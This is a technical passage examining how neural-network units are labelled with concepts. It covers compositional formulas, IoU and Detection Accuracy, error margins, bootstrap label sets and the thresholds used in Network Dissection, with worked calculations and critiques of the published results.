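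It takes surprisingly little for an extra term to raise the score. Let A be the number of pixels on which the unit is active, H the number of those that the formula covers, and E the number of other pixels it covers. Then

IoU = H / (A + E)

Adding a concept with OR brings in h more active pixels and e more inactive ones, so the score becomes (H + h)/(A + E + e). This is higher than before exactly when

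h / e > H / (A + E)

that is, when the ratio of active to inactive pixels in the addition exceeds the current IoU. If the IoU is 0.05, one active pixel for every 19 inactive ones is enough. That is about ten times the background rate, since the unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, but the unit is still inactive on 95% of what the new term adds. The requirement gets stricter as the score rises, which helps explain why later terms add less. AND NOT works in reverse, raising the score when the pixels it removes have a lower ratio than the current IoU.

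The same rule applies whether or not the added concepts belong together. Mu and Andreas looked through the ten-term formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged 31% of the units polysemantic. Of the other 88, they found that:

- 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as several kinds of tower.
- 28 followed a common visual pattern that the words did not reveal. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.
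- 10 responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue.

People had to make these judgements, because OR raises the IoU of a polysemantic unit just as it raises that of a sports-field unit.

Allowing longer formulas also raises the number of distinct labels, which Bau and colleagues used to compare layers. With single concepts, each label in the ResNet-18 layer applied to 2.61 units on average, so the 512 units had about 196 different labels. With up to three terms, the units had about 497 labels, and with up to ten, every unit had its own. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are specialised. Some of them may be, but repeats would be rare anyway because there are vastly more possible formulas than units. Labels also count as distinct when they differ by only one term, as "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" do.

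The second network Mu and Andreas studied classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its concepts were mostly words and parts of speech, and scores kept rising beyond 30 terms. One unit in their published examples has an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that requires, roughly, a noun in the first sentence and none of the words "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the second. Most sentence pairs meet those conditions, so the score probably reflects little more than how often the unit is active. Mu and Andreas mark the unit's meaning as "unclear". Another unit, which clearly responds to mentions of men in the first sentence, scores only 0.123.

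The formulas can be used, with some success, to predict how editing an input will change the network's answer. A unit for non-blue water contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole", and making the water in a picture blue changed the prediction to "grotto". This is better evidence for a formula than a higher IoU, because the edited picture was not used to choose the formula. But the same edit also fooled other networks, which suggests that it exploits a bias in the training images that these networks share, and not only a property of that unit.

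### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula, because a pair of concepts it discards may be the start of the best triple. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) made the search faster but guaranteed the best result only within the beam. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) find the best of all formulas built by adding distinct concepts one at a time. With 1,198 concepts, three operators and up to three terms, there are about 15 billion such formulas.

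La Rosa and Gilpin avoid scoring most formulas by working out how high each could score. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels of an image, of which "table" covers 30 and "white" covers 20. Even without checking the overlap, we know that "table OR white" covers between 30 and 50 of the active pixels and "table AND white" covers at most 20. If the two labels never overlap in the dataset, "table OR white" covers exactly 50. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore count pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, because they can often calculate the contribution of the single-label pixels exactly. Together with similar limits on the inactive pixels, these limits give each formula a highest and a lowest possible IoU.

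The search then runs as follows:

1. For every concept, estimate the highest and lowest IoU reachable by any formula that starts with it.
2. Take the candidate with the highest possible IoU and tighten its estimate by going through the images one by one.
3. If it still leads, extend it with every concept and operator, or compute its exact IoU if it is complete.
4. Discard every candidate whose highest possible IoU is below the best guaranteed one, and repeat until none are left.

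The search cannot discard the best formula because the estimates of the highest IoU are never too low. With Broden's labels, the search took about 96 minutes per unit on ResNet-18, roughly the same as ordinary beam search. Beam search guided by the new estimates took about two minutes.

The comparison on Broden, where pixels often carry several labels, shows how often beam search fell short:

| Network | Beam search missed the optimal formula | Average IoU for those units, beam search | Average IoU, optimal |
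|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains are small, though the averages for DenseNet fall on either side of Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. The misses also include formulas with equal IoU but different logic, which account for about a quarter of the DenseNet cases.

No search can break those ties by IoU alone, even when one of the tied labels makes a claim that the dataset can't test. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no examples of these. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without that untested claim.

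La Rosa and Gilpin remark that with no limit on formula length, the best possible IoU would converge to 1. This holds only if the labels are detailed enough to separate the active pixels from the inactive ones, since no formula can distinguish two pixels with identical labels. With enough labels, a long formula could list the places where the unit is active. Any report of a formula's score should therefore include the maximum length and the size of the concept set.

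### Detection Accuracy

Makinwa and colleagues object to using IoU both to choose a formula and to judge it, because the longer formula then wins by design. They propose a different measure for the judging:

Detection Accuracy = (images where the unit is active on some part of the concept) / (images that contain the concept)

If 100 images contain a sofa and the unit is active on at least one sofa pixel in 60 of them, its Detection Accuracy for "sofa" is 0.6. The score doesn't depend on how much of each sofa the unit covers or on its activity elsewhere. Detection Accuracy is an image-level form of precision and shares its bias towards narrow labels.

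They compared each unit's single-concept label with its formula of up to three terms, using both measures on four scene networks. Because of ties, the two Detection Accuracy figures do not always add up to 100%.

| Network | Formula has higher IoU | Formula has higher Detection Accuracy | Single concept has higher Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% of units | 43.16% | 56.45% |
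| AlexNet | 100% | 60.94% | 37.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45.31% | 53.76% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 42.82% | 56.46% |

Makinwa and colleagues conclude that Detection Accuracy reflects a formula's actual value, whereas IoU rewards its length. Detection Accuracy does remove the automatic advantage of longer formulas, but it often puts them at a disadvantage instead. When two concepts never appear in the same image, the Detection Accuracy of "A OR B" is a weighted average of the scores for A and B, so it can't exceed the higher one. For example, if a sports-field unit responds to 9 of 10 images of bullrings and 63 of 90 images of tennis courts, "bullring" scores 0.9 and "bullring OR tennis court" scores 72/100 = 0.72, although the second label describes the unit far better.

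To support their measure, they checked whether it tracks how well the network classifies scenes. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on two sets of images. The first contained every image where the unit was active or its label was present, and the second only those where both were true. They then correlated these accuracies with the units' scores. For three-term formulas in ResNet-18, the correlation on the first set was 0.27 for IoU and 0.33 for Detection Accuracy. On the second set, it was 0.12 for IoU and 0.49 for Detection Accuracy.

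They also used Detection Accuracy in the search itself. When it selected the winner from the beam, 438 of the 512 units (85.5%) received a single concept. When it served only to stop the search, so that IoU chose the formula but the search ended once Detection Accuracy no longer improved, 245 units did. The correlations between Detection Accuracy and the network's accuracy were:

| How the label was chosen | Images in either group | Images in both groups |
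|---|---|---|
| Single concept, highest IoU | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Up to three terms, highest IoU | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Highest Detection Accuracy in the beam | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Highest IoU, stopped by Detection Accuracy | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Makinwa and colleagues recommend the stopping rule, partly because it removes the need to set a maximum length. But single concepts do best on the paper's own measure.

The network's accuracy is a doubtful test of a unit's label, because a network can classify some images easily for reasons unrelated to whether the label is right. Mu and Andreas found that a unit's IoU correlated positively with accuracy in their scene network (0.31) but strongly negatively in their sentence network (−0.60), where the easily described units followed crude shortcuts such as the presence of the word "nobody". A measure of how well a label fits should work equally well whether the unit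 improves or reduces the network's accuracy.

La Rosa and Gilpin's later open-vocabulary study uses the name Detection Accuracy for a slightly different quantity, which counts pixels instead of images. It also reports IoU and "activation coverage", which is recall. For the highest range of activations, formulas built from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary covered more of the unit's activity than those built from human outlines (0.213 against 0.183) but had lower Detection Accuracy (0.109 against 0.137). Their IoU scores were close (0.065 against 0.070), so IoU alone doesn't show this difference.

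### An error margin for the whole list

Even with the right formula for comparing labels, a score measured on a limited set of inputs differs from the score that unlimited data would give. Yan and colleagues calculate by how much, allowing for the fact that the winner is the best of many. Write sim(f, c) for the score on unlimited data from the same source, and r(δ) for an error margin that a single label exceeds with probability at most δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

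|sim(f, c; D) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every label c in C

where |C| is the number of labels. The proof is short. If each label has at most a δ/|C| chance of exceeding the margin, the chance that any of them does is at most |C| times that, or δ. It follows that the winning label is at most 2r(δ/|C|) worse than the truly best one, because the data may have flattered the winner by r and shortchanged the best label by r. The result requires a finite list and inputs drawn independently.

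The margin depends on the formula and on how many inputs bear on it:

| Score | Margin r(δ) | What the symbols count |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) | n: all inputs |
| IoU | √(ln(2/δ) / 2u) | u: inputs where the unit is active or the concept is present |
| AUROC | √(ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n) | ρ: concept frequency |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which unit and label agree. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC above, is the chance that the unit is more active on a random input with the concept than on one without it. (The paper's own summary gives u as a fraction of the dataset, but its derivation needs the count.)

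Consider Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts, 95% confidence and 1,000 independent inputs in the union. The margin for IoU is

√(ln(2 × 1,197 / 0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.073

which is wider than the acceptance threshold of 0.04. On this bound alone, a unit with a measured IoU of 0.06 might have a true score of 0 or of 0.13. The margin grows slowly with the number of labels:

| Labels considered | Margin for IoU, 1,000 inputs in the union |
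|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 |
| 1,197 | 0.073 |
| 20,000 | 0.082 |
| 15 billion (formulas of up to three terms) | 0.117 |

The first row also applies when researchers score a winning label on fresh images, because they are no longer choosing among many labels. Scoring on fresh images removes the part of a high score that came from luck, but not the part that came from using a more flexible label, which may fit new images just as well.

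This bound is loose for small scores because it allows for the largest possible random variation, which occurs when the true score is 0.5. Near 0.04, a normal approximation with the same allowance for 1,197 labels gives a margin of about 0.025, which is still large compared with the threshold.

Using the number of pixels as the sample size would make the margin far too small. The bound requires independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, and Network Dissection fills in most of the activation map by interpolation. A dog that covers 5,000 pixels is closer to one observation than to 5,000, so a union of a million pixels may come from only a few hundred independent objects. The margin also does not account for wrong annotations or a change of dataset, such as the switch from ADE20k to Pascal that changed many labels.

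Rare concepts are the main difficulty for AUROC. With 1,197 labels and 50,000 images, the margin is 0.02 for a concept that appears in half of the images and 0.33 for one that appears in one image per thousand. Because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a score with a margin of 0.33 provides very little information.

Yan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 1,000 random datasets for each setting. The rare concept appeared in 0.1% of inputs, and the unit was active on 5% of all inputs, including 90% of those with the concept. AUROC and precision had much larger errors than IoU and recall. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains the concept about once, so precision is usually 0 or 1. IoU's error was smaller in absolute terms but still large relative to the score. With 1,000 inputs, its standard error is about 0.019, while the true IoU in this setting is only 0.018.

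One remedy is to exclude rare labels. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) presents INVERT, which searches for the formula with the highest AUC. When the search had no minimum concept frequency, neurons in four ImageNet networks generally reached their highest AUC with a single class. Other searches required a formula to cover at least 0.2%, 0.5% or 1% of the images. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation images, so even the lowest minimum rules out a single class. Allowing longer formulas then raised the AUC again, since OR can combine several classes into one sufficiently common label. Comparing two AUC scores from this method therefore requires knowing the minimum frequency and maximum length used for each.

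### Several labels instead of one

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of candidate labels for each unit. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labelling procedure:

1. Make 100 new probing datasets, each by drawing images at random from the original, with replacement, until the new dataset is equally large.
2. Label the unit separately on each dataset.
3. Count how often each label wins, and add labels to the set in order of frequency until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 wins.

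The method resamples whole images, which keeps neighbouring pixels together, so it doesn't rely on the false assumption of independent pixels that undermines the bound. In one test, the extra runs added only about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's computing time, because the network processes each image just once.

The researchers compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on three image networks. The table gives the average share of runs that returned the most frequent label, followed by the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

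| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2%, 2.08 labels | 66.9%, 3.11 labels |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3%, 1.34 labels | 51.2%, 5.93 labels |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8%, 6.99 labels | 53.7%, 5.61 labels |

On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection's most frequent label scored highest in little more than a quarter of the runs, so a single published label for one of those units would mean very little. The results differ too much between networks to say that either method is generally more stable.

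The paper also gives a guarantee that the candidate set contains the right label, assuming that the right label is in the concept set and that its true score beats every other label's by some margin Δ. If the right label were missing from the candidate set, at least 95 of the 100 runs must have chosen a wrong one, which is unlikely if each run has only a small chance p of error. Setting r(p/|C|) equal to Δ/2 in the error bound gives p.

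This takes a lot of data. With 1,197 labels and a lead of 0.04 in IoU, the union must contain about 13,500 independent inputs before p falls to 5%. With 1,000 inputs, the bound on p is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all come from one original dataset. If that dataset favours a wrong label, most of the runs will too. The paper also gives two different sums for the final probability, one in the main text and one in the appendix, so a coverage figure from either needs to be rederived before it is used.

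The assumption that the right label is in the concept set matters most. If the list lacked "wet road", "road" would win all 100 runs for the wet-road unit, and the method would return a one-label set that looks perfectly stable. A longer list is more likely to include the right label, but it also adds near-synonyms and overlapping formulas with almost the same scores. The lead Δ then shrinks towards zero, and the amount of data needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to 1/Δ².

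## The two thresholds: when a unit counts as active, and what score passes

Network Dissection uses two thresholds. The activation threshold (a unit's top 0.5% of activations) determines where the unit counts as active, and the acceptance threshold (an IoU of 0.04) determines whether it counts as a detector. The thresholds are not independent, because the share of pixels on which a unit may be active limits the IoU it can reach.

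### The highest score a unit can reach

Suppose a unit is active on a share a of all pixels, and a concept covers a share p. They can overlap on no more than the smaller share, and together they cover at least the larger one. So

IoU ≤ min(a, p) / max(a, p)

With a = 0.005, a concept that covers 12.5% of all pixels has a maximum score of 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, so even a unit that is active only on this concept cannot exceed the acceptance threshold of 0.04. The same is true of a very rare concept that covers 0.02% of pixels, since its maximum score is 0.0002/0.005 = 0.04. In general, if t is the acceptance threshold, a concept can have a detector only if its share of pixels is between a × t and a/t.

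The same two shares give the score that a unit gets by chance. If its activity has nothing to do with the concept, the two overlap on a share ap of the pixels, and

IoU by chance = ap / (a + p − ap)

This value rises with p and reaches its maximum, a, when the concept covers every pixel. The chance level for a single label therefore never exceeds 0.005, an eighth of the acceptance threshold.

Setting the IoU equal to t and solving for the overlap gives the recall a unit needs in order to pass, which is t(1 + p/a)/(1 + t). With a = 0.005 and t = 0.04, the results are:

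| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Recall needed to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 0.0048 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | impossible |

These figures are calculated, not measured, but they mean that the standard set by 0.04 depends on the concept's size. A unit passes for a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels if 8% of the unit's active pixels fall on it. That is 15 times what chance would give, so the match is probably real, but the unit outlines the concept very poorly because 92% of its active pixels lie elsewhere and it misses 92% of the concept. If the concept covers 9.1% of pixels, a unit fails even with 70% of its active pixels on the concept.

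The 9.1% row represents an average colour, because Broden gives each pixel one of eleven colour names. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of pixels cannot have a detector. If black covers 20%, a unit that is active only on black has an IoU of 0.025 with "black". A label that covers 0.5% of pixels would reach the same IoU if 5% of the unit's active pixels fell on it, so the unit could easily be named after an object that is often black.

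This may partly explain why Network Dissection did poorly on AlexNet's first layer, where raters accepted only 37% of its labels. Zhou and colleagues report that 36 of the 57 first-layer units with valid human descriptions were colour units. Bau and colleagues blame Broden's limited vocabulary. Relabelling the layer with a larger share of active pixels could separate the two explanations, because it would raise the highest score a colour label can reach without adding words to the vocabulary.

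The calculation needs correcting because Network Dissection adds up pixels only over images that have a label in the concept's category, so a and p should be shares of those images. This makes no difference for colours, which Broden marks in every image, but it can matter a lot for textures. The 47 texture classes average 140 images each, or at most 6,580 images in total, while each colour appears in 59,250 images on average. If a unit were active only on texture images, its active share within them would be about nine times higher, or 4.5%, and no texture would be too common to pass. The limit on the chance level would also rise to 4.5%, slightly above the acceptance threshold, although chance comes close to that limit only for a concept that covers most of the pixels. For a unit that is rarely active on texture images, the active share and the limit would fall instead.

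The later version of the method, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied to VGG-16, counts the top 1% of activations as active and keeps 0.04 as the passing score. This doubles the highest possible IoU for every concept that covers more than 1% of pixels, and a concept can now cover up to 25% of pixels and still pass, up from 12.5%. Large concepts can therefore reach an IoU of 0.04 more easily in the 2020 results than in the 2017 results.

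### What lies below the top 0.5%

Network Dissection treats an activation just below the threshold in the same way as an activation of zero. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco studied the rest of the activations by labelling each unit at several levels:

1. Collect all of a unit's non-zero activations on the probing dataset and divide them into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values.
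2. For each range, mark the pixels where the activation falls inside it. Pixels with higher activations count as inactive, just like those with lower ones.
3. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with the marked pixels.

They used the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, and the images and labels from ADE20k. The table gives averages over units, and recall and precision are calculated over pixels.

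| Activations | IoU | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.5%, single concept | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Labels for the lowest activations have by far the best scores but give almost no information about the unit. Most are combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, it gave every range labels of this kind. They call these default labels because the search returns them when activations are random.

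The chance formula explains how such labels can score so well. If a range covered 34% of the pixels and a label 54%, and the two were independent, recall would be 0.54, precision 0.34 and IoU 0.26. These values nearly match the first row of the table. An IoU of 0.27 can reflect only chance overlap at a low activation threshold, while 0.04 is well above chance at a high one.

The paper's appendix lists a variant of IoU, called ImRoU, that corrects for chance. In each image, it reduces the intersection by r times the overlap that random activity would produce, where r is a constant. With r = 1, a unit that is active at random scores about 0. Any label that covers the whole image, such as a scene, also scores about 0, because even random activity would fall entirely within it. The correction therefore removes scene labels even when a unit responds to a type of scene.

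Default labels follow activations near zero, which are not always the lowest. ResNet-18's last layer ends in a ReLU, a step that replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest activations are in range 1. The last layer of DenseNet-161 has no such step, and there the values near zero are in the middle. In a sample of 128 units, the shares of ranges with default labels were:

| Network | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 |
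|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In ResNet-18, most of the activation range between zero and the top 0.5% has a specific label. These labels often become narrower as the activation rises. Unit 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings, and in many pictures the weaker activations surround the object that the strongest ones mark. For other units, the labels change subject. Unit 368 has labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so someone who looks only at its top 0.5% would miss that it is polysemantic.

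La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units polysemantic when they considered all five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the top activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective. The rise also follows partly from the criterion, because a unit counts as polysemantic unless the labels in all five ranges are related, and each extra range adds another chance of an unrelated label.

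To check whether weaker activations affect the network's predictions, the researchers masked one range of activations at a time and counted how often the predicted scene changed. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions. Masking the five ranges, from lowest to highest, changed 9.7%, 12.9%, 12.3%, 11.6% and 13.8%. The network clearly uses activations that Network Dissection ignores. But the ranges probably contain very different numbers of activations, so similar percentages don't mean that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one. The highest range includes the top 0.5%, and masking the whole range raised the share of changed predictions by only 0.9 percentage points compared with masking the top 0.5% alone.

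Dividing activations into ranges lowers the scores of units that follow one concept with varying strength. If a unit is active on exactly the pixels that show a dog, with equal numbers in each of the five ranges, its IoU for "dog" is 0.2 in every range. A single low threshold would give this unit an IoU of 1. The researchers chose k-means over equal slices because they hoped it would keep activations with a shared meaning together. They settled on five ranges because with more, the scores fell slightly and fewer than 30% of the labels were new.

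### Moving the activation threshold

Lowering the threshold changes the kinds of labels that units receive. La Rosa and colleagues labelled 100 units at six thresholds, counting the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of activations as active. As the share grew, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. This is expected from the ceiling, because common concepts gain the most from a larger active area.

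The researchers argue that size can't be the explanation, because colours and objects have similar average areas. That argument is weak if they mean the area within pictures that contain the concept. IoU depends on the area across the whole dataset, and colours cover much more of that because nearly every picture contains them. More convincingly, when they ran the test starting with the lowest activations, they got a different mix of labels for the same share of active pixels. Size alone would have given the same mix.

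To illustrate how the activation threshold affects a single score, suppose a concept covers 5% of pixels and a unit tends to be more active on those pixels than elsewhere.

| Activations counted as active | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Top 1% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Top 5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Top 20% | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The unit is the same in every row. A researcher who wants high recall would choose the top 0.5%, one who wants high precision would choose the top 20%, and one who wants a high IoU would choose the top 5%. Lowering the threshold slightly makes some more pixels active, and if a share h of them lie on the concept, the IoU rises exactly when

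h / (1 − h) > IoU

When only the top 0.5% of activations count as active, the IoU is 0.09, and lowering the threshold raises it if more than about 8% of the newly included pixels are hits. Precision falls if fewer than 90% of them are hits, while recall can never fall. The result of comparing metrics at one fixed threshold may therefore depend on which metric that threshold happens to suit.

Researchers could tune the threshold separately for each metric, but trying more thresholds on the same data, like trying more labels, can raise the best score but never lower it. A fair comparison would choose the threshold on one part of the probing dataset and compute the score on another.

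A fixed share of active pixels also works poorly for units that are rarely active. If a unit is above zero on only 0.1% of positions, which would be ordinary for a sparse autoencoder feature, its top 0.5% includes positions where the activation is zero, so the threshold is zero. Bau and colleagues define the mask as every pixel at or above the threshold, so this unit's mask would cover the whole image unless the software handles this case separately. Counting every activation above zero as active, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL, avoids this problem, but it would bring back the default labels for units that are weakly active on most inputs.

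Researchers can also learn the threshold during training. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, search a layer for directions that stand for concepts and learn each direction together with its own threshold. The training objective favours assigning each image patch to only a few concepts, and it penalises any direction that is active on too many patches. They then use Network Dissection to name the directions.

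They first tested the method on artificial data with three concepts, where each patch belonged to one concept. A concept's strength ranged from 2.75 to 5 in patches that had it and from 0 to 2.25 in the others, so a cut-off between 2.25 and 2.75 separates the two groups. Each learned detector had an IoU of 1 with one concept and 0 with the other two. Each concept covers a third of these patches, so if only the top 0.5% had counted as active, the detectors could have scored at most 0.005 × 3 = 0.015, and all three would have failed the 0.04 test. Counting a fixed share of activations as active can therefore greatly understate how well a detector matches its concept, although real activations rarely leave such a clean gap.

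### Averaging over thresholds

Another way to avoid choosing a single threshold is to average over many thresholds. Aksoy (2025) tried this in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* for attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a network's prediction. The maps concern whole predictions instead of units, but the scoring problem is the same, because a map with a number for every pixel has to become a mask before anyone can compute its IoU with an outline.

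Aksoy compared seven methods for making such maps on 500 photographs of skin lesions. She scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and computed its IoU with the outline of the lesion at 19 cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.95. The average IoU of four of the methods was:

| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
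| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its IoU is the same at all three cut-offs, which Aksoy attributes to its use of whole image patches instead of single pixels. The reversals are not general, since XRAI comes first at two of the three cut-offs and the same method scores lowest at all three.

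The last column is the area under the curve of IoU against cut-off. Aksoy reports that LIME's area is 10% below its IoU at every cut-off, but this is only because the interval of cut-offs has a width of 0.9, so a constant IoU of 0.1565 gives an area of 0.141. Dividing the area by the width would give the average IoU and remove the difference.

Applying the same idea to units requires choosing how to space the cut-offs. Equal steps in activation would give most of the weight to high values that few pixels reach, while equal steps in the share of active pixels would give most of it to low activations, where default labels score well. The average therefore still depends on a choice, although a less arbitrary one than choosing a single cut-off. Scores that use only the order of the activations, such as AUC, don't require choosing cut-offs or their spacing.

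### Where 0.04 comes from

Bau and colleagues introduced the acceptance threshold in 2017 without saying why they chose 0.04. They write that a different threshold changes the number of detectors in every network, but that the networks' "relative orderings remain stable". Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in the journal version.

Freiesleben objects that the threshold is surprisingly low and unexplained. He adds that even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units exceed 0.04 for any concept. He concludes that there is only weak evidence that single units represent concepts.

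The ceiling weakens part of this objection. If a concept covers 1.5% of pixels, the ceiling is 0.33, and a unit with an IoU of 0.3 has more than 90% of its active pixels on the concept. An IoU of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that the unit and the concept match "to 30%", as he puts it. For large concepts, a threshold of 0.04 is even too strict. But he is right about concepts of roughly the same size as the unit's active area, where a unit can pass with more than 90% of its active pixels outside the concept. Raising the threshold for every concept would fix this but would exclude more large concepts. At 0.1, for example, no concept that covers more than 5% of pixels could have a detector.

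Researchers have to check whether orderings are stable, because the definition doesn't guarantee it. For example, two networks might each have 100 units, with a different best label for every unit. In network A, 60 units have an IoU of 0.05, 20 have 0.03 and 20 have 0.02. In network B, 40 units have an IoU of 0.15 and 60 have 0.03.

| Acceptance threshold | Unique detectors in A | Unique detectors in B |
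|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 40 |

Network A is ahead only at 0.04. The ordering is the same at every threshold only if one network never has fewer detectors than the other. Bau and colleagues report that the orderings stayed the same among the networks they tested, which included versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet. This is useful evidence about those networks, but it may not apply to newer ones, and it doesn't show whether any single unit's label is justified.

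Their claim also covers only the acceptance threshold. Suppose one network has many units for large concepts, such as walls and sky, and another has units for small objects. Counting the top 1% of activations as active instead of the top 0.5% could raise many units in the first network above the 0.04 IoU threshold, but few in the second. Bau and colleagues describe IoU as comparable across networks, which is most plausible when the networks have units for the same concepts.

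*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023), an earlier paper by Doumanoglou and others, removes the acceptance threshold by taking the area under the curve of detector count against threshold, from 0 to 1. A unit with an IoU of 0.15 counts as a detector at every threshold from 0 to 0.15, so it adds 0.15 to the area. The total is therefore the sum of all the best-match scores, which is 4.0 for network A and 7.8 for network B. The paper's other score does the same for unique labels, so it is the sum of the highest IoU that any unit reaches with each label.

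These sums change only slightly when a unit moves from 0.039 to 0.041. But one unit at 0.4 counts as much as ten at 0.04, and units for large concepts still add little because summing doesn't raise the ceiling on their scores.

Later work also used the 0.04 threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it in 2022 to compare labels from two datasets. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied it to networks that read chest X-rays, with 14 concepts such as types of lung damage. They acknowledge that the threshold affects how many detectors a network has, and say they are interested in comparing the number between models. For example, a network had 100 detectors instead of 65 when its training gave extra weight to rare diseases, even though its diagnoses did not improve.

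Khakzar and colleagues also changed the meaning of the threshold by computing the IoU for each concept only over images that contain it. Suppose a unit marks the same spot in the lungs on every X-ray, covering 0.5% of the picture, and a disease's outline covers 10% of the picture and always includes that spot. Over the images that show the disease, the IoU is 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, so the unit passes as a detector even though it marks healthy patients' X-rays in the same way. If 5% of the images show the disease, summing over all images gives 0.00025/0.00975 = 0.026, and the unit fails. Comparisons within the study all use the same formula, but its detector counts can't be compared with the original method's.

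### Comparing a layer with random mixtures of its units

The most convincing use of the acceptance threshold is the rotation experiment mentioned earlier, in which Bau and colleagues compared the units in AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of those units. The experiment tested two possible explanations for interpretable units. One is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so the units are not special. The other is that training aligns concepts with individual units, so mixing the units should destroy the matches. Bau and colleagues treated the first explanation as the default because earlier work on image networks had reported no difference between single units and random combinations.

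If f(x) is the layer's 256 activations and g is the rest of the network, the output is g(f(x)). The researchers drew Q at random from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space and replaced f(x) with r = Q f(x). Replacing g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) then leaves the output unchanged for every image.

Bau and colleagues found that the full rotation, Q, removed 80% of the unique detectors. They also rotated the layer in steps along the shortest path from no rotation to Q, and the number of detectors decreased as the rotation grew. They conclude that interpretability is separate from discriminative power, the ability to tell classes apart, because the original and rotated layers have exactly the same discriminative power.

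This comparison avoids most of the problems with 0.04. Both layers have the same number of units and are tested with the same images, concepts and activation threshold, so each concept has the same maximum possible score and the same chance level before and after the rotation. If 0.04 is too low for small objects, it is too low in both layers, so that can't by itself explain the difference. The size of the drop still depends on the passing score, and a value other than 0.04 might have given 60% or 95%. The original units that passed may also be poor detectors, because the experiment only shows that many more original units than mixtures of them reach 0.04.

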